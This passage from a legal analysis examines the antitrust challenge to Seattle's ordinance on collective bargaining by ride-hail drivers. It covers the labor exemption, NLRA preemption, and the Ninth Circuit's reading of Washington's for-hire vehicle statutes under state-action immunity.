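Joint bargaining can also be legal under the labor exemption, which requires neither a clear state policy nor state supervision. Congress created the exemption because courts had used the Sherman Act against unions. According to the FTC's January 2025 *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity*, unions were the defendants in twelve of the first thirteen successful suits under the Act. In 1908 the Supreme Court confirmed that workers' joint action could violate the Act.

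The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labor "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and restricted injunctions in disputes over terms of employment. Courts read it narrowly and kept ruling against unions, so Congress passed the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. That act defined a labor dispute to include disputes over working terms even if the two sides do not stand "in the proximate relation of employer and employee". In 1941 the Supreme Court held that judges must read the Sherman, Clayton and Norris-LaGuardia Acts together, which turned the limits on injunctions into a general exemption from antitrust liability.

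In 2022 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and most of New England, applied this exemption to independent contractors. Thirty-seven jockeys in Puerto Rico had refused to race, and racehorse owners sued them for an illegal boycott. The trial court held that contractors could not use the exemption. The First Circuit reversed in *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños*, relying on the 1932 definition. It regarded the stoppage as a core labor dispute because the jockeys wanted higher pay and safer conditions. The court said the main question was whether the two sides were fighting over "compensation for their labor". The Supreme Court declined to hear the owners' appeal.

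The FTC adopted this reading in its policy statement by a 3–2 vote and promised not to challenge contractors who provide labor and act together for better pay or conditions. This was a marked change from its 2017 brief in the Seattle case. The FTC cited the Clayton Act's protection of "any person or persons", a phrase wider than "employees". It also cited a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that "contracts of employment" in a 1925 statute included contractors' agreements to perform work. Finally, it noted that Congress left the labor exemption alone when it removed contractors from federal bargaining law in 1947.

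Other decisions support the opposite conclusion. In 1942 the Supreme Court denied the exemption to fishermen who bargained jointly over the price of their catch, because they were selling a commodity. In 1949 it ruled against stitching contractors who ran workshops with machines and overhead costs. In a 1981 footnote, it said that the exemption protects labor organizations and "not an independent contractor or entrepreneur". The FTC set the footnote aside because the Court had not needed it to decide the case, and explained the other cases as disputes over goods or business profits.

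Uber drivers fall between the jockeys and the workshop owners. A jockey brings skill and effort to someone else's horse, but a driver usually supplies a car as well as labor. An article in The Sling, which argues that the exemption should protect all workers, quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp as saying that drivers sell "a combination of their labor and usage of their cars". In 1970 a federal appeals court denied the exemption to truckers who owned their vehicles because it found that they wanted a better return on their equipment, not a raise. If a new contract increases a driver's share of a $20 fare from $15 to $16, it is hard to say how much of the extra dollar is wages and how much is return on the car.

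The Ninth Circuit's description of the Seattle market would make the labor exemption even harder to claim. The panel described drivers as fixing the fees they pay for ride-referral services, as if the companies were their suppliers. A dispute over the price of software looks less like a labor dispute than one over a driver's earnings, although both concern the same percentage of the same fare. Seattle based its defense on state-action immunity, and the panel did not rule on the labor exemption.

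In 1968 the Supreme Court allowed a musicians' union to regulate orchestra leaders who were independent contractors, because the leaders competed with union members for work and wages. The lawyers Dmitri Iglitzin and Jennifer Robbins made a narrower argument on similar grounds, that a union could bargain for contractor drivers if they competed with unionized drivers who were employees. Garden pointed out that many cities have no such employees.

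Even a broad exemption might not cover everything the ordinance required. The Supreme Court has held that the statutes protect what a union does on its own but do not by themselves protect the contract it signs with a company. For employees, the Court filled this gap with a second exemption, which it inferred from federal policy in favor of collective bargaining. Contractors have a weaker claim to that protection because federal bargaining law excludes them. A broad exemption would let drivers organize and refuse to work without fear of an antitrust suit, but a company's duty to bargain with them would still have to come from a state or local law.

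The FTC's statement offers drivers limited security. The FTC acknowledged in the statement that its position does not bind courts, other enforcement agencies or private plaintiffs, so Uber or the Chamber could still sue. It also noted that no court had yet decided whether the exemption covers gig workers. The agency's policy director sounded more confident in the press release (FTC, 2025), saying that the antitrust laws "do not prevent gig workers from collectively organizing". The Federalist Society commentary *Parting Shots* contends that the agency's theory contradicts about a century of case law.

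Political support for the statement was also short-lived. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that an outgoing majority should not announce future enforcement policy days before a new president took office. He did not discuss whether the majority's reading of the law was correct, and he became the agency's chairman the following week. The statement appears to have remained in place until at least July 2026, when Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission adopted policy statement clarifying antitrust liability exemption* (2025), an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, listed it as adopted and recorded no later change. The agency has withdrawn at least one other policy from the same era, on health apps, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

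### Why the companies lost on labor law

The Chamber also argued that federal labor law displaced the ordinance, but it lost that argument entirely. Although the National Labor Relations Act does not mention preemption, the Supreme Court has inferred two kinds from it, each named after a case. *Machinists* preemption stops states and cities from regulating conduct that Congress deliberately left to "the free play of economic forces". *Garmon* preemption stops them from regulating conduct that the Act even arguably protects or prohibits, so that they do not interfere with the National Labor Relations Board.

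To support its *Machinists* claim, the Chamber compared contractors with supervisors, whom Congress had removed from the Act by the same 1947 amendment. It quoted a House report that praised people who give up collective security for individual opportunity, but the Ninth Circuit found that the passage was about supervisors. Congress also added a section for supervisors, with no equivalent for contractors. As twelve states and the District of Columbia pointed out in the State of New York's *Brief for the States as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellees* (2017), that section freed employers from any "national or local" bargaining law that would treat supervisors as employees.

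The panel based its comparison of contractors with farm workers on a 1982 Ninth Circuit decision from Arizona. In that case, the court held that states may regulate a group's bargaining as they see fit when Congress leaves the group out of the Act and says nothing more.

The *Garmon* claim was awkward for the Chamber because it required some showing that drivers might be employees, which Uber and Lyft denied elsewhere. Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, a party claiming *Garmon* preemption must offer evidence from which the Board could reasonably rule in its favor. The Chamber offered none. It only listed cases pending before the Board, which did not count as evidence because the Board had not decided them.

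In the National Law Review's *Seattle Ordinance Giving Drivers Right to Collectively Bargain Not Preempted by NLRA*, Jackson Lewis lawyers saw a "potential silver-lining" for workers' advocates in this part of the ruling and suggested that it might encourage state laws similar to Seattle's. Within the Ninth Circuit, states and cities could now regulate contractors' bargaining if antitrust law allowed it. Such regulations would be less secure if drivers' legal status changed. The *Garmon* ruling rested on the Chamber's failure to produce evidence, so a challenger who could show that particular drivers were arguably employees might still succeed.

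## How specific a state's authorization must be

Seattle could claim state-action immunity only if the State of Washington had clearly articulated a policy of displacing competition. The city relied on four short statutes, all older than Uber and Lyft. Judge Lasnik and the Ninth Circuit panel reached opposite results on these statutes, largely because they disagreed about how much a legislature has to spell out in advance.

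### The Washington statutes

The legislature passed two statutes on taxicabs in 1984 and two nearly identical ones on other for-hire vehicles in 1996. Each pair consists of a statement of purpose and a list of powers. In the 1996 statement, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in full, the legislature called private for-hire transportation "a vital part of the transportation system". It declared that the safety, reliability and stability of the service were matters of statewide importance and that regulating it was an essential function of government. It also said it intended to let local governments regulate these services "without liability under federal antitrust laws".

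The 1984 version came two years after Boulder lost its immunity case in the Supreme Court. Washington's legislators may have been trying to spare their own cities the same result.

The list gives cities six powers:

1. to regulate entry into the business;
2. to require a license for each vehicle, and to revoke it;
3. to control the rates charged for the service "and the manner in which rates are calculated and collected";
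4. to regulate routes and operations, including access to airports;
5. to set safety and equipment requirements;
6. to adopt "any other requirements" that ensure safe and reliable service.

Some of these powers plainly restrict competition. Limiting entry keeps out newcomers, and fixing fares ends price competition for passengers. Nobody in the case doubted that a Washington city could do both. But the list does not mention drivers' pay, their contracts with companies, or collective bargaining, so the city council relied on the sixth power, the catch-all.

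### Lasnik's reading

When Lasnik halted the driver lists in April 2017, he thought it "far from clear" that state law covered what the city was attempting, but by August he had changed his mind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2017) repeats the phrase "far from clear".

Lasnik gave great weight to the "without liability" clause in his order for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. In many immunity cases, the state statute does not mention competition, so the court has to ask whether the power the statute granted would foreseeably reduce competition. Lasnik thought he could skip that inquiry because anticompetitive results in Washington, he wrote, "were not merely foreseeable, they were expressly authorized".

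The companies objected that no one had ever used the statutes this way. Lasnik agreed that the ordinance was novel but held that a city does not lose its immunity through "creativity" in pursuing the legislature's goals. He quoted a 1985 Supreme Court opinion, which explained that legislatures create agencies to handle problems they cannot foresee or are not competent to solve, and that an agency would lose much of its usefulness if it needed express permission for every measure. Lasnik thought the same was true of cities. Requiring a statute to name this exact type of regulation would demand "prescience" from legislators and leave cities unable to respond to new problems.

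Lasnik placed the ordinance under the sixth power. The council had found that collective negotiation reduced accidents elsewhere in the transportation industry, and he declined to consider whether it would do so in Seattle. He reasoned that if federal judges reviewed such findings in immunity cases, they would end up supervising local policy whenever someone alleged that a city had used its authority unwisely.

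On appeal, the City of Seattle explained the council's reasoning in more detail. Drivers who negotiate their own terms are more likely to stay in the job and gain experience. Drivers who earn enough feel less pressure to work too many hours, skip breaks, speed, or put off repairs. The Chamber did not contest these findings on appeal.

Lasnik's reading gives the antitrust clause a practical effect and respects the reasons a state might have for leaving the details to its cities. His precedents fit less well. He cited several decisions in which explicit authorization had settled the matter, including one about a California law on where car dealers could open or relocate and one about an Arizona ban on lawyers' advertising. In those cases the state had authorized the specific restraint that the plaintiffs challenged. Washington had authorized regulation in general and several restraints by name,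 but it had not named collective bargaining by drivers.

### The Ninth Circuit's reading

Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a court must find express state authority for the anticompetitive conduct before it may ask which results were foreseeable. The panel quoted an earlier decision stating that a foreseeable result "cannot create state authorization itself". Such a result can only show how far an existing authorization reaches.

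If a state lets a city cap the number of taxis, the immunity extends to higher fares because they are a foreseeable result of the cap. The panel thought Seattle had reasoned backward, inferring that the state must have authorized driver bargaining because a city worried about safety might turn to it.

The panel also set a strict standard for the first step, asking whether the state had "specifically authorized the conduct alleged to violate the Sherman Act". It found nothing in the four statutes showing that the legislature had contemplated drivers fixing their compensation. The third power, over rates, came closest, but the judges read it as covering what passengers pay. They treated the fees companies charge drivers as part of a different market and read the catch-all as limited to the same subject as the rest of the list.

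The "without liability" clause did not give the city immunity either. The Supreme Court had said in *Ticor* that a state may not confer immunity on private persons "by fiat", and in *Hallie* that it may not validate a city's anticompetitive conduct simply by declaring it lawful. The panel concluded that a general statement of intent could not replace a policy on the particular restraint.

The judges considered it significant that Uber and Lyft did not exist when the legislature acted, and doubted that lawmakers could have imagined them. But they said this was "not, on its own, the dispositive factor". A statute can therefore cover a technology that lawmakers did not foresee, though the panel did not explain how a court should identify such a statute.

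Seattle's position had support in a 1978 case about Louisiana cities that ran electric utilities, in which the Supreme Court said that a city need not point to "a specific, detailed legislative authorization". The panel replied in a footnote that the same opinion requires the legislature to have "contemplated the kind of action complained of". Much of the dispute depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of action. Washington's legislators had certainly contemplated city rules that reduce competition in the for-hire business, but they had probably never thought about drivers and dispatchers agreeing on a price.

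### Precedents that favor the city

*Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985), the source of Lasnik's passage on delegation, concerned trucking rates in four states. Trucking companies belonged to private bureaus that submitted joint rate proposals to state commissions, and the federal government sued the bureaus for price fixing. Three of the states had statutes that explicitly permitted joint proposals. Mississippi's statute only required its commission to prescribe "just and reasonable" rates, without specifying how. The Supreme Court found a clear policy in all four states. It reasoned that Mississippi had plainly decided that a regulator, not the market, would determine trucking rates, and that the state could leave the details to its commission.

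This precedent strongly supports Seattle. Mississippi's legislators had not mentioned collective action by competitors, and the Court did not require them to. It also held that a state may permit a restraint on competition without compelling it. Seattle could therefore argue that Washington, too, had announced its intent to displace competition and left the method to a regulator.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce answered this well in its opening brief, pointing out that Mississippi's statute specified both a type of restraint (setting rates) and a field (transporting general commodities within the state). The truckers' joint proposals concerned those rates. Washington's statutes also grant a power over rates, but the Chamber read it as covering fares. The U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC made the same distinction in their joint brief.

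Oddly, the Chamber's reading of the Washington statutes would let the city approve a cartel that raises passenger fares, but not bargaining between drivers and a company over the company's share. Suppose Harbor Rides and its competitors jointly propose a minimum fare to the airport, and the city approves it. That arrangement looks very much like Mississippi's, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Reply Brief of Appellants* (2017) accepted that the statutes would cover an agreement among transportation providers on passenger fares. The Chamber may be right about what the legislature wrote, since regulated fares were an old feature of the taxi business and driver bargaining was not. But its reading shows that the clear-articulation test has little to do with which restraint does more harm.

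*City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) helps Seattle in a different way. Columbia, South Carolina, restricted the size, location and spacing of billboards, and a new competitor complained that the city was protecting the established billboard company. The state's zoning statutes let cities regulate land use and the construction of buildings and other structures, but made no special provision for the billboard industry. The Supreme Court easily found a clear policy, because zoning is meant to override business freedom and a spacing rule necessarily protects existing billboards.

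The Court also said in *Omni* that a city's authority for immunity purposes must be broader than its authority under state law, because otherwise every claim that a city had misapplied a state statute would become a federal antitrust case. The City of Seattle compared this standard to the immunity of judges, who keep their immunity even when they misread the law, unless they plainly had no jurisdiction at all. It also cited a 1988 Ninth Circuit case in which San Jose had used an urban blight statute to redevelop land that the developers suing it said was not blighted. The Ninth Circuit held that San Jose was immune even if the land was not blighted.

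The Chamber's lawyers replied that Seattle had taken a kind of action the legislature never contemplated, whereas San Jose had, at worst, made a factual mistake in taking a kind of action the legislature had contemplated. *Omni* can be distinguished in a similar way. Zoning always excludes somebody, so any use of the zoning power reduces competition. A city can regulate taxi safety for years without anyone agreeing on a price, so the power to do so is a much weaker basis for inferring that the legislature authorized price agreements.

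### Precedents that favor the Chamber

*FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013) is the Supreme Court's most demanding decision on clear articulation. A public hospital authority in Albany, Georgia, owned one of the county's two hospitals and arranged to buy the other. State law gave such authorities general corporate powers, including the power to acquire hospitals. The Court refused immunity because ordinary companies can also make acquisitions, and most acquisitions do not create a monopoly. Granting that power therefore does not show that the state wanted competition to end.

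Georgia did limit competition among hospitals in another way, by requiring permission to open a new one. The Court held that this was not enough, because authorizing some restraints in an industry does not show that the state contemplated others that are "only tangentially related".

The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on that sentence. The comparison is fair for the listed powers, because authority to limit taxi numbers and fares does not imply authority over drivers' pay. Seattle answered that Washington's legislature had stated in writing that it wanted to displace competition, while Georgia's had expressed no such wish when it gave hospital authorities their corporate powers. The panel did not fully answer this point, holding only that such a statement carries little weight.

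In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house could not find a lawyer who would examine the title for less than the minimum fee on the county bar association's schedule, which the state bar enforced. Virginia regulated the practice of law heavily, but the Supreme Court found no state policy against price competition among lawyers and denied immunity. The case supports the Chamber's basic claim that regulating an industry does not permit every restraint within it. It is weaker evidence on the Washington statutes because Washington, unlike Virginia, had addressed displacing competition.

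None of the four precedents matches Seattle's case. Washington was more open about its willingness to displace competition than Mississippi, South Carolina, Georgia or Virginia. But Seattle's restraint was less closely related to the powers the state had listed than the restraints in *Southern Motor Carriers* and *Omni* were. The result therefore depended a good deal on the antitrust liability clause and the catch-all, the two provisions that the federal agencies attacked.

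### The catch-all and the immunity clause

The U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC argued that Lasnik had merged the question of whether state law lets a city act at all with the question of whether it lets the city act anticompetitively. They said he had found authority for the ordinance in the sixth power and then treated the second question as settled. Under *Phoebe Putney*, a city has to show both kinds of authority.

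The agencies then argued that, on Lasnik's reasoning about the catch-all, Seattle could let tire manufacturers agree on the prices they charge taxi operators, because good tires make taxis safer. It could do the same for mechanics, since careful repairs also protect passengers. The agencies thought the legislature could not have meant this. The Chamber's lawyers extended the list to fuel suppliers, landlords and grocery stores.

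The example is effective because Lasnik had refused to examine the council's findings. If a court won't examine whether a measure promotes safety, a council can protect a favored trade just by claiming that the measure does.

In the *Brief for the States of New York, Hawai‘i, Illinois, Iowa, Maine, Maryland* (2017), New York and the other states that supported Seattle said that an arguable effect on safety was not enough for a measure to qualify. The restraint still had to be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the delegated power. That standard would presumably exclude the tire cartel, but it also applies to driver bargaining.

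To link driver bargaining to the city's regulatory authority, the states cited Congress's finding in the National Labor Relations Act that denying bargaining rights leads to strikes that impair the safety and operation of commerce. They added that Uber and Lyft drivers resemble employees in many ways, so a city might well think of giving them the rights they would have had as employees. These arguments make driver bargaining a logical measure, but it is harder to call it an ordinary one, since no American city had tried it before 2015. The Chamber argued that the legislators of 1996 had little reason to be thinking about labor relations, because federal law already governed bargaining between taxi companies and drivers who were employees, and the state could not have regulated it.

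On the immunity clause, the two agencies relied on the rule that a state cannot confer antitrust immunity merely by declaring private conduct lawful. The City of Seattle replied that Washington had instead set up a program of public regulation and stated that the program might displace competition, as the first part of the immunity test requires. Seattle also read the Supreme Court's disfavor of the immunity as a warning to courts not to infer a policy of displacing competition from thin evidence. It argued that no inference was needed here because the legislature had stated the policy outright.

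Seattle had the stronger argument. The rule, which goes back to *Parker*, explains why a state must do more than recite the right words, but it does not show that the words are irrelevant to the state's intent.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a stronger argument in its reply brief. It conceded that the clause proves the legislature wanted to allow some anticompetitive regulation, a point both sides accepted, if only because of the powers over entry and fares. But it argued that the clause does not identify which regulation it covers, so a court has to go back to the phrase "for hire transportation services" and the list of powers, as it would if the clause were not there. This reading gives the clause almost no effect, and courts usually assume that legislators add words for a reason. Still, the argument answers Lasnik's claim that the results were "expressly authorized" without relying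 on the rule about fiat.

### The states' objection

On July 5, 2018, Washington, thirteen other states and the District of Columbia asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. In the State of Washington's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the States of Washington and California* (2018), they argued that the panel had read the statutes too narrowly in three places. They said it had stressed the word "vehicles" where the legislature wrote "vehicle transportation services", considered the rates charged to passengers but not "the manner in which rates are calculated and collected", and ignored the words "any other requirements" in the catch-all.

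The point about rates has some force. When a passenger pays $20 through an app and the company withholds $5, one could call the deduction part of how the company collects the fare. The federal agencies had already given the best reply in their 2017 brief, which read the whole phrase as a rule about what customers pay. The grammar supports that reading, because the city may control the calculation of rates "charged for providing" the service, and dividing the money afterward does not change the fare or how the passenger pays it. A court reading the power generously could still have taken the states' view, but it is hard to say that the legislature expressed that view clearly.

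The states argued more broadly that the panel had demanded more detail than the Supreme Court does. They cited *Southern Motor Carriers*, *Omni* and *Hallie*, and predicted that legislatures would have to list every way a city might use its authority, now or in the future.

In its opening brief, the Chamber said that a state must authorize both anticompetitive regulation in the field and the "discrete" form of anticompetitive conduct. In its reply brief, it took a softer position, writing that a legislature need only authorize anticompetitive regulation in the "particular field" concerned and need not name collective bargaining or any other form of regulation. The panel's language is closer to the opening brief's position. The panel faulted Washington for having no statute "expressly authorizing private parties to price-fix the fees" at issue.

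The difference would matter to anyone drafting a new law. Suppose a legislature let cities regulate payments between drivers and dispatch companies and stated that it meant to displace competition over those payments, but did not mention bargaining. The law would satisfy the test in the Chamber's reply brief but might fail under the panel's wording, although the Mississippi statute in *Southern Motor Carriers* was no more explicit about joint action. The panel cannot have meant to overrule that decision, which it distinguished partly because Mississippi had legislated for "the very market at issue". The safest reading is probably that Washington lost because its statutes did not reach the market in question, and that the panel's stricter phrases describe that failure. Because the wording leaves some doubt, a cautious legislature would still mention bargaining explicitly.

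In their brief, the states also agreed with the panel that Washington had not authorized "private pricefixing arrangements", but called this irrelevant because the Chamber was challenging a city ordinance. The admission was awkward because the Chamber challenged the ordinance precisely for letting private parties settle a price. If Washington had not authorized that, the states needed the city's approval of each contract to turn it into public regulation, and the panel had already refused to treat the ordinance as a unilateral restraint.

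### What Washington told the court

Washington's attorney general's office had also filed a brief before the ruling, in December 2017. It argued that the ordinance fell within the authority the state had delegated to its cities and that companies like Uber and Lyft provide for-hire transportation services under the statutes. The State of New York called the filing an "unusual step" and asked the judges to defer to Washington's position, citing a 1998 decision of the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court.

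States ask courts to deny immunity more often than to uphold it. They opposed immunity in the Boulder, title insurance, dental board and Georgia hospital cases, usually because they feared that under a loose test courts would find anticompetitive policies in laws that had none. But in *Hallie*, Wisconsin joined a brief supporting Eau Claire, and the city won.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dismissed Washington's brief in a footnote. It said that the current attorney general had no special insight into what the legislature had contemplated decades earlier, and that no legislator had signed the brief. The panel did not discuss the state's view when it interpreted the statutes.

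That was a significant omission, because the state's support removes one of the main reasons for reading such statutes narrowly. A state that tells a court it did delegate the power does not need protection from authorizing a cartel by accident, which was the Supreme Court's worry in *Ticor*. And since the immunity exists out of respect for the states, it is strange to reject a state's own account of its law without explaining why.

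Courts also have good reasons not to treat the state's word as decisive. The test looks for a policy that the state had already adopted, and in Washington the legislature makes that policy; an attorney general cannot add to a statute. If a brief could supply the missing clarity, immunity might change after an election, and companies could not tell from the statutes whether an agreement was legal. A legislative vote also meets the demand for public responsibility in *Dental Examiners* far better than a filing in a lawsuit between other parties. Even in 2018, Washington's lawyers defended only the state's right to delegate and expressed "no opinion about the wisdom" of the policy behind the ordinance.

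Under a reasonable rule, a court would rarely find immunity when a state says it did not authorize a restraint, because there is then no state policy to respect. A state's statement that it did authorize the restraint would count as evidence of what an ambiguous statute means and could decide a close case, but it would not make up for a statute that fails to address the subject. The same limit applies to another of Seattle's arguments, that Washington's supreme court reads grants of power to cities liberally and gives weight to a city's interpretation. That approach can settle whether an ordinance is valid under state law, but it cannot relax the federal requirement that the state's policy be clear.

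On this view, the panel should have answered the state's brief, but the brief probably would not have changed the result unless the judges already thought the statutes could be read Seattle's way. The legislature could amend the statutes at any time, which was a simpler remedy. The panel described the regulation of companies like Uber and Lyft as a policy matter "properly left to the Washington state legislature".

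## Whether taxi statutes covered ride-hail apps

The Ninth Circuit panel's reading of Washington's statutes depended on its view of what Uber and Lyft sell. The panel saw drivers, like passengers, as customers, who pay the companies to find passengers and process payments. It used the term ride-referral services for this matching and treated it as a separate market from the one in which passengers buy rides. The judges wrote that Uber and Lyft "do not fulfill the requests for transportation services", because the drivers do.

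Based on that distinction, the panel concluded that the two provisions that best supported Seattle, the antitrust clause and the catch-all power, did not apply. Both concerned transportation services, so neither covered a fee for something else.

### Following one $20 fare

Harbor Rides, the hypothetical company described earlier, keeps $5 of a $20 fare and passes $15 to the driver. Both sides in the lawsuit accepted that Washington law lets a city control the $20 fare. They disagreed about whether it also lets a city control how the company and driver divide that fare.

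| Part of the fare | Ninth Circuit | U.S. Department of Justice and FTC | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 from the passenger | Price of a ride; the power over rates covers it | Price of a ride; the power over rates covers it | Price of a ride; the power over rates covers it |
| $5 kept by Harbor Rides | Price of a referral, which the driver buys; not covered | What the company has left after paying the driver; not covered | Part of running a transportation service; covered |
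| $15 for the driver | What the driver has left after paying the fee; not covered | Price of the driver's services, which the company buys; not covered | Part of running a transportation service; covered |

Seattle relied mainly on the catch-all provision for its authority to regulate how the fare was split into $5 and $15. The states that later asked for a rehearing also argued that the power to regulate how fares are "calculated and collected" covered this split.

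The city's undisputed power over fares already affects what drivers earn. If Seattle cut a $20 fare to $18 and Harbor Rides still kept a quarter, the company's share would fall from $5 to $4.50 and the driver's from $15 to $13.50. On the panel's reading, the city could not claim immunity for an agreement that cut the company's share of a $20 fare from $5 to $4, even though the passenger would still pay $20. This limit makes more sense as a reading of what legislators intended than it does in purely financial terms, since they could easily have wanted to protect passengers from high fares without considering how drivers and dispatchers split them.

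### Ambulance dispatching in Reno

The panel said that the Ninth Circuit's own precedent, *Medic Air Corporation v. Air Ambulance Authority* (1988), "forecloses" Seattle's broad reading. That case was a dispute between two companies that flew patients to hospital in Reno, Nevada. Air Ambulance, set up by two local hospitals, used helicopters. Medic Air flew airplanes and had twice started and abandoned a helicopter service. In 1983 the local health department made Air Ambulance the county's only air ambulance dispatcher. Other companies therefore had to get patients through their rival, although the department's rules required the dispatcher to rotate among the companies.

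Medic Air sued under the Sherman Act. It claimed that Air Ambulance discriminated against it in dispatching and charged predatory prices for helicopter flights, low enough to drive a competitor out. It also claimed that the hospitals discriminated against it at their landing pads. The Ninth Circuit held that Air Ambulance's dispatching monopoly was immune because Nevada let local governments grant exclusive ambulance franchises and the health department supervised the dispatcher. But the immunity did not protect Air Ambulance if it used the dispatching system to push Medic Air out of flying patients.

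The panel in the Seattle case concluded from this that dispatching vehicles and carrying passengers are different markets, and that immunity in one does not extend to the other. Seattle's authority to regulate rides therefore did not give it immunity for restraints on referrals.

The 1988 decision supports that conclusion less than the panel suggested. Nevada's franchise law was about operating ambulances, yet the court accepted it as authority for a monopoly on dispatching them. The 2018 panel refused to extend Washington's transport statutes to dispatch in the same way. The 1988 court denied immunity for flying the ambulances because the local health board had the power to exclude competitors from that business but had not used it, and this "dormant power" was not enough. "The state must act if immunity is to exist," the court wrote. Seattle's council, by contrast, had passed an ordinance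 about the contracts in dispute.

The State of Washington and its allies objected in a footnote to their brief for rehearing that *Medic Air* has no bearing on how to read a state statute for this purpose. That is mostly right, but they were wrong to add that the case involved no state policy to displace competition, since Nevada's franchise law expressed one. *Medic Air* shows that a court can treat dispatching and carrying as two markets. Whether a legislature writing about one of them meant to include the other is a separate question, on which the case slightly favors Seattle.

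### Light bulbs in Michigan

The panel's other comparison, to the 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case *Cantor v. Detroit Edison Co.*, was stronger. An electric company in Michigan supplied its customers with light bulbs at no extra charge. A state commission with "complete power and jurisdiction" over utilities had approved the program, and the company had to continue it as long as the approval stood. Company executives said the purpose was to increase electricity use. The plaintiff complained that the free bulbs shut competitors out of a large part of the bulb market.

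The U.S. Supreme Court refused immunity. The statute that created the commission did not mention light bulbs, and nobody had cited any other Michigan law regulating the bulb trade. Neither the legislature nor the commission had investigated whether the program was desirable or how it affected competition. Other utilities the commission regulated did not give bulbs away. The justices inferred that Michigan's policy on the matter was neutral, so the commission's approval did not carry out any state policy.

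The panel compared passenger fares to electricity rates and referral fees to light bulbs. The comparison is closer than it first looks because, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in the Michigan case, Detroit Edison reported the cost of the bulbs to the commission as part of the cost of providing electric service. Customers were presumably paying for the bulbs through their regulated rates, but the justices still treated the bulbs as a separate business. That makes it hard to argue that a city's power over the $20 fare must include the $5 fee simply because the fee comes out of the fare.

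The comparison with *Cantor* is imperfect because people buy bulbs from shops unconnected to an electric company, while a driver can use a referral only to sell a ride. Seattle's council had also made findings about how bargaining would affect safety and reliability, whereas Michigan's commission had made no investigation. The council's findings help the city only a little, because the decision in *Cantor* depended on the state's policy, and Washington's legislature had not studied drivers' contracts, just as Michigan's had not studied bulbs.

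### The market for drivers

The U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC also relied on *Cantor*, but their joint brief distinguished the market in which passengers buy transportation from the market in which companies hire drivers. In the second, drivers are the sellers and companies the buyers, the reverse of the panel's account. The agencies read every item on the list of city powers as concerning what passengers receive or pay. That reading fits the power over rates, but it is a little too simple for safety equipment, since a rule on equipment also determines what operators must buy.

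The agencies took no position on whether Uber and Lyft are themselves transportation services, but assumed for the sake of argument that Judge Lasnik was right to say they are. Their reasoning did not depend on the answer, because even a taxi company, which clearly sells rides to the public, finds its drivers in a separate market.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that Uber and Lyft only assist drivers, who do the transporting. It compared the companies to health insurers, which contract with doctors, control what they charge and handle the billing, but do not provide medical care. The Chamber added that Seattle had not tried to refute this. Seattle could have replied that patients buy insurance separately from care, to cover the risk of large bills, while a passenger who opens Uber's app buys only a ride.

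The Chamber also had a fallback argument, which restated the agencies' point. Even if Seattle was right that drivers sell their labor to Uber and Lyft, which then sell transportation to the public, the Chamber argued that the companies would still be dealing with drivers in one market and passengers in another, and that the legislature had authorized restraints only on sales to passengers.

This fallback supports the ruling better than the panel's own description of the business. The panel noted that drivers fulfill the ride requests, but that proves little, because drivers at an ordinary taxi company do too, and nobody concludes that the company provides no transportation. A later court that regarded Uber as a transportation company would have to reject the panel's description, but it could still deny immunity by accepting the agencies' division between passengers and drivers.

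### GPS makers and telephones

At oral argument, the companies told Lasnik that they supplied technology to people who happened to drive for hire, and that the statutes applied to them no more than to the maker of a GPS device on a driver's dashboard. In his August 2017 order for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, Lasnik called it "disingenuous" for the companies to claim that the statutes did not cover them.

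Lasnik reasoned that the companies, unlike GPS makers or car mechanics, had contracts with drivers about carrying passengers, matched those drivers with riders through their software, and handled billing and payment. In their own complaint, the plaintiffs had credited the apps with helping to meet unmet demand for passenger transportation. Lasnik also cited a federal judge in California who had concluded in 2015 that Uber was "most certainly a transportation company, albeit a technologically sophisticated one", and had noted that Uber advertised itself as "Everyone's Private Driver".

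Lasnik held that a company does not leave the for-hire business by using apps instead of telephones, or contractors instead of employees. After the ruling, the State of Washington and the states that joined it likewise wrote that using smartphones in place of "payphones" changed nothing.

Lasnik had the stronger argument that Uber belongs to the industry the statutes address. A GPS maker sells the same device to tourists and taxi drivers and has no part in any particular trip, whereas Uber has a part in every trip its drivers make through the app. But a statute can apply to a company's industry without covering all of the company's contracts. A power to set freight rates, for example, is not obviously a power over truckers' pay. Lasnik read the statutes broadly, as he thought the Supreme Court required, and so concluded that they covered Uber's contracts with its drivers.

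Seattle found some support for a broad reading in a definition elsewhere in the state code that applied to taxicab companies. Under that definition, transporting people includes "any service in connection with" receiving, carrying and delivering them. Finding a driver for a waiting passenger sounds like a service in connection with receiving that passenger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce answered that the definition belonged to a different title from the for-hire statute, and that in any case it meant carrying people from one place to another. The first objection is fair but limited, and the second gives almost no meaning to the words "in connection with".

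### The panel on new technology

Uber dates from 2009 and Lyft from 2012, more than a decade after the newer statute. The Ninth Circuit counted this gap against the city but did not treat it as decisive on its own.

On the panel's reasoning, the age of the statutes mattered less than which market they covered. If Seattle capped the fares that passengers pay through Harbor Rides' app, it would be regulating a rate charged for carrying a passenger, even though no legislator in 1996 had seen such an app. The Chamber itself said that it was not treating the companies' use of new technology as decisive. Even if the legislators had foreseen smartphone dispatch and described it in detail, the drivers' fees would still have been outside the statute on the panel's reasoning if cities had been given power only over what passengers pay.

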